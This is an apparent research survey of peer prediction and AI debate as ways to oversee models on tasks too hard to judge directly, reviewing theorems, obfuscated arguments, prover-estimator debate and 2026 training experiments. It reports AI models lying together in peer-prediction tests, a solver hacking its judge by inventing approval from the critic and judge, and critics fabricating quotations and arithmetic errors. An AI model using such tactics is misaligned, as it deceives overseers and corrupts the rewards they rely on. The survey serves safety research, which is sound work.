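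An agent earns no reward for information that only it has. If a participant has noticed a new flaw in a proof and nothing in the other answers relates to it, mentioning the flaw won't help the expert predict those answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, so that no agent can be sure it is the only one that knows something. They propose the same remedy for collusion, and in their slides they describe both uses as "more like heuristics than robust solutions". The lack of reward for unique information is a serious limitation for open research, where a discovery is valuable partly because nobody else has made it.

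The score covers the target's whole text, typically 300 to 1,000 words, most of it reasoning. This lets the method handle proofs and essays that voting can't compare. However, a source can raise its score by helping the expert predict the others' vocabulary, layout or usual line of argument. An original essay may predict the other essays poorly even if it is the best one.

### When several participants lie

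The theorems show only that an agent can't gain by being the only one to lie. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four Llama-3.1-8B participants with one, two or three deceptive members. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single liar scored lower than the honest participants. When at least half the group was deceptive, the liars scored higher, so training on these scores would have rewarded deception.

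A much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, did better. The honest participants still scored higher when two of the four lied, but the results were mixed when three did. The researchers also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned if it had switched from honesty to deception, or the reverse, while the others stayed the same. Honesty scored higher on average whatever the make-up of the group. This comparison matches the theorems more closely because it measures what one agent gains by changing its own behaviour.

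These liars did not coordinate, because each was told only to give a false but convincing answer. Agents that trained together for many rounds could learn to tell matching lies, which would predict one another much better. Qiu and colleagues list protection against collusion as an open problem.

### Versions that score verdicts or pooled answers

Peer prediction can also work without an expert, because a program can estimate mutual information by comparing two agents' answers across several similar questions. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) studied mechanisms of this kind, partly because agents in earlier schemes could settle on uninformative answers. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) proves that these mechanisms need a minimum amount of data. With three or fewer pairs of answers, any unbiased estimate of a measure that never rewards garbled reports must average zero.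 With four or five pairs of yes-or-no answers, the only such measure that works is determinant mutual information, apart from rescaled versions of it.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* uses a score based on this measure. Several discriminator models, built on different base models, evaluate a generator's answers, and the score rewards the discriminators for informative verdicts. The method does not change any model's weights. Scoring verdicts helps with essays because the program only has to compare short judgments, however long the text is. But discriminators that share a misconception would still predict one another's verdicts.

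Anthropic's *Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025) applies a related idea to a single model. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and help predict one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. Such labels can bring out a concept the model already has, but the search could also select labels that reflect a consistent misconception.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* uses three small models that answer in turn, each after reading the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the pooled answer. Each earlier answer gets a score for how much it raises its model's probability of writing the pooled answer. Each model then trains to repeat its own answer, with a larger update for a lower score, so the score does not act as a reward. With the paper's settings, an answer with a score of −3 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with a score of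 3.

The formula makes every model's own answer more likely, even when it conflicts with the pooled answer, although the paper describes these larger updates as corrections. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks still rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, and the paper reports that ordinary self-training does not explain the gains. The models may have benefited from reading one another's answers, so the results are weak evidence that the peer-prediction score itself helps.

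## Debate as a game: why honesty should win and when it does not

Unlike peer prediction, debate uses a judge to decide whether an answer is right. The judge may be much weaker than the models, and debate relies on a second model to show the judge where an answer goes wrong.

### The rules and a small example

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so the game is *zero-sum*. Copies of one policy can play both sides, and a model trained to predict human verdicts can do most of the judging. After training, a developer can use the opening answer without running the debate.

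The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this holds, a false answer loses to an opponent who exposes it, and both agents do best by being honest. The agents choose their own answers, so both may give the same one.

One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six, but Alice says seven. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to test all 16. In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

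| Disputed range | Alice's count for each half | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 (she says 7) | 1–8: 4, and 9–16: 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 (she says 3) | 9–12: 1, and 13–16: 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 (she says 2) | 13–14: 1, and 15–16: 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 (she says 1) | 15: prime, and 16: not prime | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice's two counts must add up to her previous false one, so at least one of them is false in every round. If she had truthfully said six, she could have given two true counts every time, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge. A range of a billion numbers would take only 30 rounds.

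Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a weak image classifier. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. It was right 88.9% of the time when one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit named in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. The debaters chose pixels by search and were not trained, so the experiment shows that honesty has an advantage in this game but not that a model would learn to be honest.

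### What optimal play can decide

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to describe how far debate could extend a judge's reach. Let $H$ be a judge that works in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent supplies evidence $x$ for the judge to check, the pair can handle the larger class NP. If an opponent can then reply with $y$, Alice wins when

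$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

This means she has a statement $x$ that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially too, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how many bits of the transcript a judge must inspect and finds that very few can be enough.

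The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the agents have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of PSPACE problems, and that a theory of debate should be about learning.

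Unlimited computing power matters in the prime-counting example because Bob has to know the true count for each half. He can count the primes among 16 numbers, but not among all numbers of up to several hundred digits. In that case, he may know that Alice's total is wrong without knowing which half to dispute.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found several dishonest tactics and ways to counter most of them. For example, debaters used an ambiguous word and later changed what they claimed to have meant by it. With models, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so that the opponent can question the copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute, so it can't adapt its answer to the dispute.

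They had no fix for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it doesn't imply F, and if A is false, the first claim is false. Bob can't tell which claim to attack unless he knows whether A is true. Alice can defend each claim the same way, with new uncertain statements. After ten rounds of splitting, the full argument has 1,024 claims, only one of them false. If Bob guesses at each split, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

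A long, honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. In both cases, one debater defends a complicated argument, the other insists that it contains a flaw somewhere, and the steps the judge checks are correct. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct dishonest arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying. An expert may sense that an argument is suspicious, but an intuition built on hundreds of similar problems is hard to justify to a judge who hasn't seen them.

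They conclude that when debaters have limited power, a judge can trust little more than what the debaters could have written out in full for checking. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) accepts that restriction. In its protocol, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a much more powerful liar, but someone has to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that people can follow may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

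### Putting probabilities on the parts

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, who acts as generator, is called the *prover*, and Bob the *estimator*.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives his probability that the true answer is yes.
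2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims. Bob gives a probability to each combination of them being true or false.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. She splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until the judge can check the remaining claim directly.

Alice's reward when $k$ levels remain is

$$r_k = \frac{a_k\,(m_k - \hat p_k)}{\rho^k}$$

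Here $\hat p_k$ is the probability Bob assigned earlier to the current claim. The protocol draws truth values for the new subclaims from Bob's probabilities and sets $m_k$ to 1 if they make the current claim true and 0 if they don't. At the last level, $m_k$ is the judge's verdict. Alice's call $a_k$ is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Dividing by $\rho^k$ makes later levels count for more. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average the more Bob's first estimate favours her answer.

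Suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One subclaim is false, but neither player knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If we ignore the factor $\rho^k$ and assume that the subclaim's truth is revealed, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages zero. Saying that 90% is too high also averages zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows more than Bob about which subclaim is false.

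But suppose that all ten subclaims are true and Bob is the liar. He can give the same probabilities to support his false verdict that the main claim has no chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim, so Alice can win little by exposing him.

The theory rules out such cases with a *stability* condition. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is judged wrongly with probability at most $\epsilon$, the main claim comes out wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the positive studies are wrong, so $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. If an argument has ten steps that must all be correct, $\rho$ is 10, because a single error is enough to make the main claim wrong and the errors can fall on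 different steps in different cases. The July 2026 revision of the paper introduced this definition to correct an error in the original main theorem.

### What the guarantee is worth

The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her arguments are stable, honesty earns her at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly every question, where $d$ is the depth of the debate, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy that Alice might choose, there is an estimator of limited size who holds her average reward to

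$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice answers correctly}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a small error. If Alice is right on 70% of the questions, a good estimator can therefore hold her to about 70% of what she could earn by always being right.

This second part doesn't need stability, so if an argument is unstable, an honest prover may lose her reward, but a dishonest one still won't win on average. One way to make an argument stable is to vote across many independent pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check.

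Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computing needs as comparable to Alice's, but the bound is loose. It includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. It also grows with $1/\eta^2$. With $\rho = 4$ and a depth of five, the honest reward is 1/4,096, so $\eta$ has to be smaller than that, which adds a factor of more than 16 million. A real estimator might need far less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

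In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plain-language account of the protocol, Beth Barnes praised the theory but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscation is a problem. She argued that it doesn't solve her original examples and that the original stability condition excludes arguments in which errors add up, such as proofs that need every step. The revised condition admits these arguments but can leave very little reward for honesty. For a proof with ten necessary parts at each of three levels, or 1,000 steps, the reward would be only 1/10,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a program check the mathematical parts of an argument and reserving debate for claims supported by many pieces of uncertain evidence.

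Irving added in the same discussion that the estimator has to know what the prover knows. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to steer the debate away from flaws that Bob can't suspect.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a newer protocol whose guarantees hold in the worst case, not only on average. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even an honest debate can leave a safety problem, because agents that follow the rules truthfully can still disclose unwanted information through the transcript.

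### An equilibrium that training may not reach

The guarantee concerns a leader-follower equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds a nearly perfect response to it. Under the theorem's conditions, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium, but the theorem gives no method for finding one. The proof constructs Bob by gradient descent, correcting his probabilities wherever Alice can tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure, because each step needs the true answers. The procedure proves that a suitable Bob exists, but real training has to find him from the judge's verdicts alone.

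Training both players at once can also move them away from an equilibrium. Let $a$ be the amount by which Alice's lying exceeds its equilibrium level, and $b$ the amount by which Bob's checking falls short of its own. Suppose Alice's payoff is $ab$ and Bob's is $-ab$, so that lying pays when Bob is lax and checking pays when Alice lies. With a learning rate of 0.1, one simultaneous update gives

$$a \leftarrow a + 0.1\,b, \qquad b \leftarrow b - 0.1\,a$$

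The equilibrium is at $a = b = 0$, but the players circle around it, and each update takes them about 0.5% further away. After 100 updates they are 1.64 times as far from it as at the start. Irving and colleagues worried about a similar cycle, in which both agents become honest, forget how to spot lies, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. They suggest training against a pool of earlier opponents, which sometimes helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a strong response.

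They also say that a developer can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has succeeded. That holds only if Bob is close to his best response. If Bob is badly trained, Alice could get a high reward by lying well.

### The first attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning on QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of several thousand words. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the oracle that settled the final claims. They updated the estimator in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the oracle's labels. They updated the prover with GRPO in every fifth iteration, so it received about 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations.

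They report that the agents fell into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Their measurements suggest instead that the agents hardly learned at all. The prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator should have moved away from its starting policy and received higher rewards. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%. In a sample debate from a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could read the passage.

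Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient training. I don't think the experiment can establish that. The oracle's rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness, whereas the theorem assumes a reliable final verdict. The estimator trained on labels instead of the zero-sum reward, so this was not quite the game the theorem describes. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear learning either, but the larger model's run was also short, at 120 iterations in four days. The debates were shallow and none had a deliberately hidden flaw, so the protocol's defence against obfuscation remains untested. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the framework.

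The study does show that a small model may be unable to play the game well enough to learn from it. The theorem assumes that the players can split a claim into relevant parts. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports that a simpler form of debate produced some learning on the same reading test with larger models, though the judge was trained on the correct answers.

### When there is no true answer

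The theorems assume that each question has a correct answer. In prover-estimator debate, a human judge's verdicts on the simplest claims determine which answer counts as correct. If those claims concern values, the guarantee covers only what follows from that judge's values, and a judge with different values would make a different answer "correct".

Debate can still be useful in such cases. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday, where Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Which place is nicer is a matter of taste, but the debate also brings a relevant fact to the judge's attention by raising how long a passport takes. If the judge can rank any two destinations, Alice's only safe opening is the destination the judge would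 like best. Barnes and Christiano likewise had their debaters argue about which answer was better, because whether a claim is "true" can be ambiguous.

This works only if the judge's preferences are consistent. A judge who prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii gives Bob a winning reply to every opening, so Alice has no best answer to learn. Options may also be too different to compare. Irving and colleagues would let an agent win by arguing successfully that a question can't be settled, but they warn that debate becomes useless if agents can always win this way.

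A biased judge is a harder problem, because agents that train to win will learn to appeal to the bias. Irving gives the example of safety researchers who want to believe that a new method works. In 2018, he and his colleagues proposed testing whether debate can lead biased judges to better answers on moral questions, but their own experiments used only images. The theory therefore does not guarantee that debate improves value judgments, though it gives some reason to hope that debate will expose factual errors behind them.

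## What reinforcement learning on debate has produced

Most early experiments on debate used models that hadn't been trained to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained Llama-3-8B to debate questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Training the debaters made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent brought no such gain. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the study couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

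In 2026, two groups used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train debaters that choose their own answers. In the larger study, adding a critic kept a weak judge reliable for much longer. In the smaller one, the critic learned to mislead the judge, but the answers still improved.

### One model playing both sides

In the larger study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style problems. One player, Alice, writes a solution that ends in a final answer, and the other, Bob, writes a short critique of it. A smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. Each player can reason before writing, but neither the other player nor the judge sees that reasoning.

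The judge votes eight times on each debate. Alice's reward $r$ is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is $1 - r$. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The same model plays both roles, and each role supplies about half of the training data.

The judge solves about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. Kenton and colleagues chose this arrangement to imitate a future in which a developer uses its previous model to judge the next one.

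The experiments compared debate with two other kinds of training. In single-player training, which is ordinary RLAIF, the judge reads Alice's solution without a critique. In the other kind, an answer key replaces the judge. The debate and single-player runs used answer keys only to measure the results.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that a developer would keep only Alice's first answer, as in the original debate proposal, so Bob exists only to make the training rewards more accurate. They compare him to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, it doesn't matter if Bob lies, as long as Alice's answers get better.

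### Accuracy and the judge's reliability

The table gives the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on problems outside the training set.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this as recovering 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the distance between the judge alone and the answer key:

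$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

The percentage is uncertain because it divides one small difference by another. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the low end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. If the answer-key peak were instead at the low end of its interval, the figure would be 66%. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The study had four debate runs, three single-player runs and one answer-key run.

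The single-player model's accuracy rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, whereas accuracy under debate levelled off and stayed there. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that holds its best accuracy is more useful than one whose accuracy later falls.

To measure reward hacking directly, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

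$$\text{MCC} = (t - f)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here $t$ is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Of all the answers, $p$ is the share that are correct, and $q$ is the share that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct. At first the judge accepts 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. After Alice learns to sound more convincing, the judge accepts 68 of the correct ones and 25 of the wrong ones.

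| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's average reward | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 73% |
| MCC | 0.52 | 0.25 |

The judge's accuracy falls only slightly, because most of the solutions are correct and a judge that accepts nearly everything is still usually right. The MCC, which measures how closely the verdicts correlate with correctness, halves. It would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject correct answers.

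The MCC fell steadily during training in the single-player runs but stayed stable for much longer with a critic. Kenton and colleagues think this is also why debate reached a higher peak, since Alice spent more of her training learning mathematics and less learning persuasion, but they have not established the mechanism.

Slower learning may account for part of the difference. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The single-player runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how soon a slower-learning Alice would start to fool the judge without an opponent. But Alice's accuracy under debate stopped rising about 40% of the way through training and didn't fall afterward, which counts against this explanation.

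### What Alice learned with and without an opponent

Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments that looked like remarks by Bob or the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language and mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

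In one of the paper's examples, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which gives 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 would always come next. She then invented approval from Bob and the judge, and called it an "easy win". The real judge agreed with her.

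The correct answer is 704. Letter 9 may have been typed before lunch, or it may arrive at any point while the secretary works through the pile. If $k$ of the first seven letters are still untyped, there are $k + 2$ possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all 128 subsets of those seven letters gives 704. The judge repeated Alice's steps without asking about letter 9, an omission a critic could point out.

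With Bob present, Alice stopped impersonating people, though she still took shortcuts. In another example, she had to find the smallest value of an expression and gave about 15.86. Bob replied in under 100 words that her answer depended on a case that can't occur, because she needed her cubic equation to have three real roots there and it has only one. He was right, the true minimum is about 15.97, and the judge ruled against Alice.

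Many of Bob's critiques were less useful. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. One version of his instructions was to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and another was to present the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both, because he received a reward only when Alice lost.

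### Keeping the critic from winning every debate

Bob has an advantage because he reads Alice's solution before he writes and can tailor his critique to it, while Alice's solution has to hold up against whatever he says. In early runs without a length limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because long critiques easily swayed the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects every solution, correct and incorrect ones earn the same reward, so training doesn't steer Alice toward correct ones.

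Kenton and colleagues therefore limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words, Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

The word limit also restricts honest criticism, because a subtle error in a long argument may take more than 150 words to explain. A critic who can't explain the error can't stop Alice from being rewarded for it. Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking to be the normal outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. Needing a word limit to restrain them is a serious weakness, because a more capable critic might mislead the same judge in 50 words.

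They used *cross-play* to check whether the players were still improving, matching a player from one point in training against an opponent from slightly earlier or later. Win rates between current versions can't show this, because Alice might win 60% of debates throughout training whether she and Bob improved at the same speed or learned nothing. Alice kept getting better against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob kept getting better against a fixed Alice until about 25%. There was no clear sign of the cycles that debate's theorists worry about. But the comparisons covered only versions 5% of training apart, so they don't show whether a late Alice could still handle tricks that Bob had used near the start.

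Some other changes to the game failed:

- When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and chose the better one, Alice learned to hack it faster than in the ordinary single-player version.
- Making Alice write in short, numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and the later decline was steeper.
- Allowing draws, or using a critic that didn't learn, worked no better than having no critic in preliminary runs.

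Another experiment suggests that the judge limits how much a critic can contribute. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with an answer key. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

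### A weaker judge and players told to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. It could no longer solve most problems itself and had to rely on the debaters. Without a critic, Alice fooled this judge quickly. Adding a critic slowed this, and letting Alice reply to the critic, which had not helped with the normal judge, slowed it further. With both, Alice's accuracy was nearly as high as under the normal judge with only a critic.

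The debates were poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations of her own. Her first answers still improved, and a developer would keep only those answers.

In another test, Alice's instructions told her to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first she complied, and sometimes gave herself away by writing that she was supposed to be wrong. With training, she learned to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. It also recovered without Bob under the normal judge, though it didn't last as long, so debate doesn't fully explain the recovery. Convincing a judge is probably easier with a correct solution than with a false one.

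When Bob also had instructions to mislead the weakened judge, training didn't stop him from inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing him, but Alice improved about as much as usual. These are mild tests, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a learned habit of deception. Kenton and colleagues left learned deception for later work.

### Better answers from a misled judge

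Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment with a similar design. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH. In the two-turn version, the critic replied once to the solution. In the four-turn version, the debater who wrote the solution then answered the critic, and the critic replied again.

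With the Llama judge, training with either kind of debate produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, though less accurate ones than training with an answer key. But in the four-turn version, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it said a solution looked correct, then attacked it in its last turn, when the other debater could no longer reply.

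A solver can learn from a judge that rejects most of its correct work, as long as the judge rejects wrong work more often. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution then receives four times as much reward on average, so training favours it. A judge that accepts 98% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones provides a much weaker signal. Debate pushed the Llama judge towards rejecting correct solutions, while training without a critic pushed Kenton's judge towards accepting wrong ones.

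This helps explain how accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse. It doesn't make the process safe, because the 15-point difference in the example could fall to zero as the critic improves. Kenton's runs without a word limit suggest this can happen.

The two studies differ in several ways that could account for their results:

- **Room to improve.** The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems. Kenton and colleagues think this led Wells and colleagues to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which made the task artificially hard. Gemini began with more to learn, both about solving problems and about criticising solutions.
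- **Limits on the critic.** Kenton and colleagues kept critiques under 150 words after seeing what longer ones did. A 768-token critique can run to several hundred words.
- **The last word.** The critic spoke last in both versions of the Qwen experiment. Bob also spoke last in the main Gemini experiment, but he had only one short turn and couldn't change his position.
- **The judge.** Flash Lite reasoned through each problem before voting. When Kenton and colleagues took that ability away, their own critic began to bluff in much the same way as the Qwen critic.

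Neither study varied all of these separately, so it is unclear which matters most. The Qwen results also come from a single random seed. When Wells and colleagues used the Qwen model as the judge, the different kinds of training produced about equally accurate solutions, probably because that judge was almost always right at the start, so a critic could add little.

### Testing debate without training

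Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to predict their effects by selecting from a model's existing outputs. For each question, a debater writes 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge gives each solution-critique pair a score between 0 and 1. *Best-of-n* selection then draws $n$ solutions and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Among critiques, it keeps the one that lowers the judge's score most.

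If $N$ solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best ($N$), the chance that best-of-n picks the one with rank $R$ is

$$\left(\frac{R}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{R-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that none of the $n$ draws ranks above $R$, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when $n$ is 1 and an 18% chance when $n$ is 10. Raising $n$ therefore simulates how training pushes a model towards whatever the judge rewards.

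Arcadia Alignment used this method on 28 questions from programming tests, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. The debaters included Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. On the programming questions, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this effect. Adding a reply to the critic raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where letting the solver think for longer worked better than debate.

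Critiques selected for doing the most damage to the solver were about as useful as an ordinary critic's. This seems to conflict with the Gemini experiments, in which critics that didn't learn brought no benefit. A possible explanation is that best-of-n treats each question separately. It can pick a solution that happens to fool the judge, but it can't learn a trick that works on every question, as the single-player Alice did. A fixed critic may be good enough until the solver finds such a trick. Arcadia Alignment doesn't regard its result as conclusive, partly because the estimates became noisier as selection got stronger.

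One of its examples shows that a critic can win with a false calculation. A program contains a formula for how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point on a star-shaped network. Arcadia Alignment presents one critique as successful because it finds a case where the formula fails, a centre point with two neighbours. The formula gives 6, and the critique gives 4 as the correct answer. The correct answer is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach the first neighbour, one to come back, and three more on average to reach the second. The judge was still right to reject the program, since its formula is wrong in this case.

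The method is also expensive. With 20 replies to each critique, a single question takes about 52,500 model calls and costs about $500. Each extra turn multiplies the number of calls.

### When a judge benefits from a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a judge recognise correct solutions, without training any models. A strong model solved programming and logic problems, a copy of it then agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems.

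The table below shows the judge's *macro-F1*, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, weighting both groups equally. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution is right 61% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.38. In the middle column, the model that wrote the solution also argues for it, with no opponent.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Debate |
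|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
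| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

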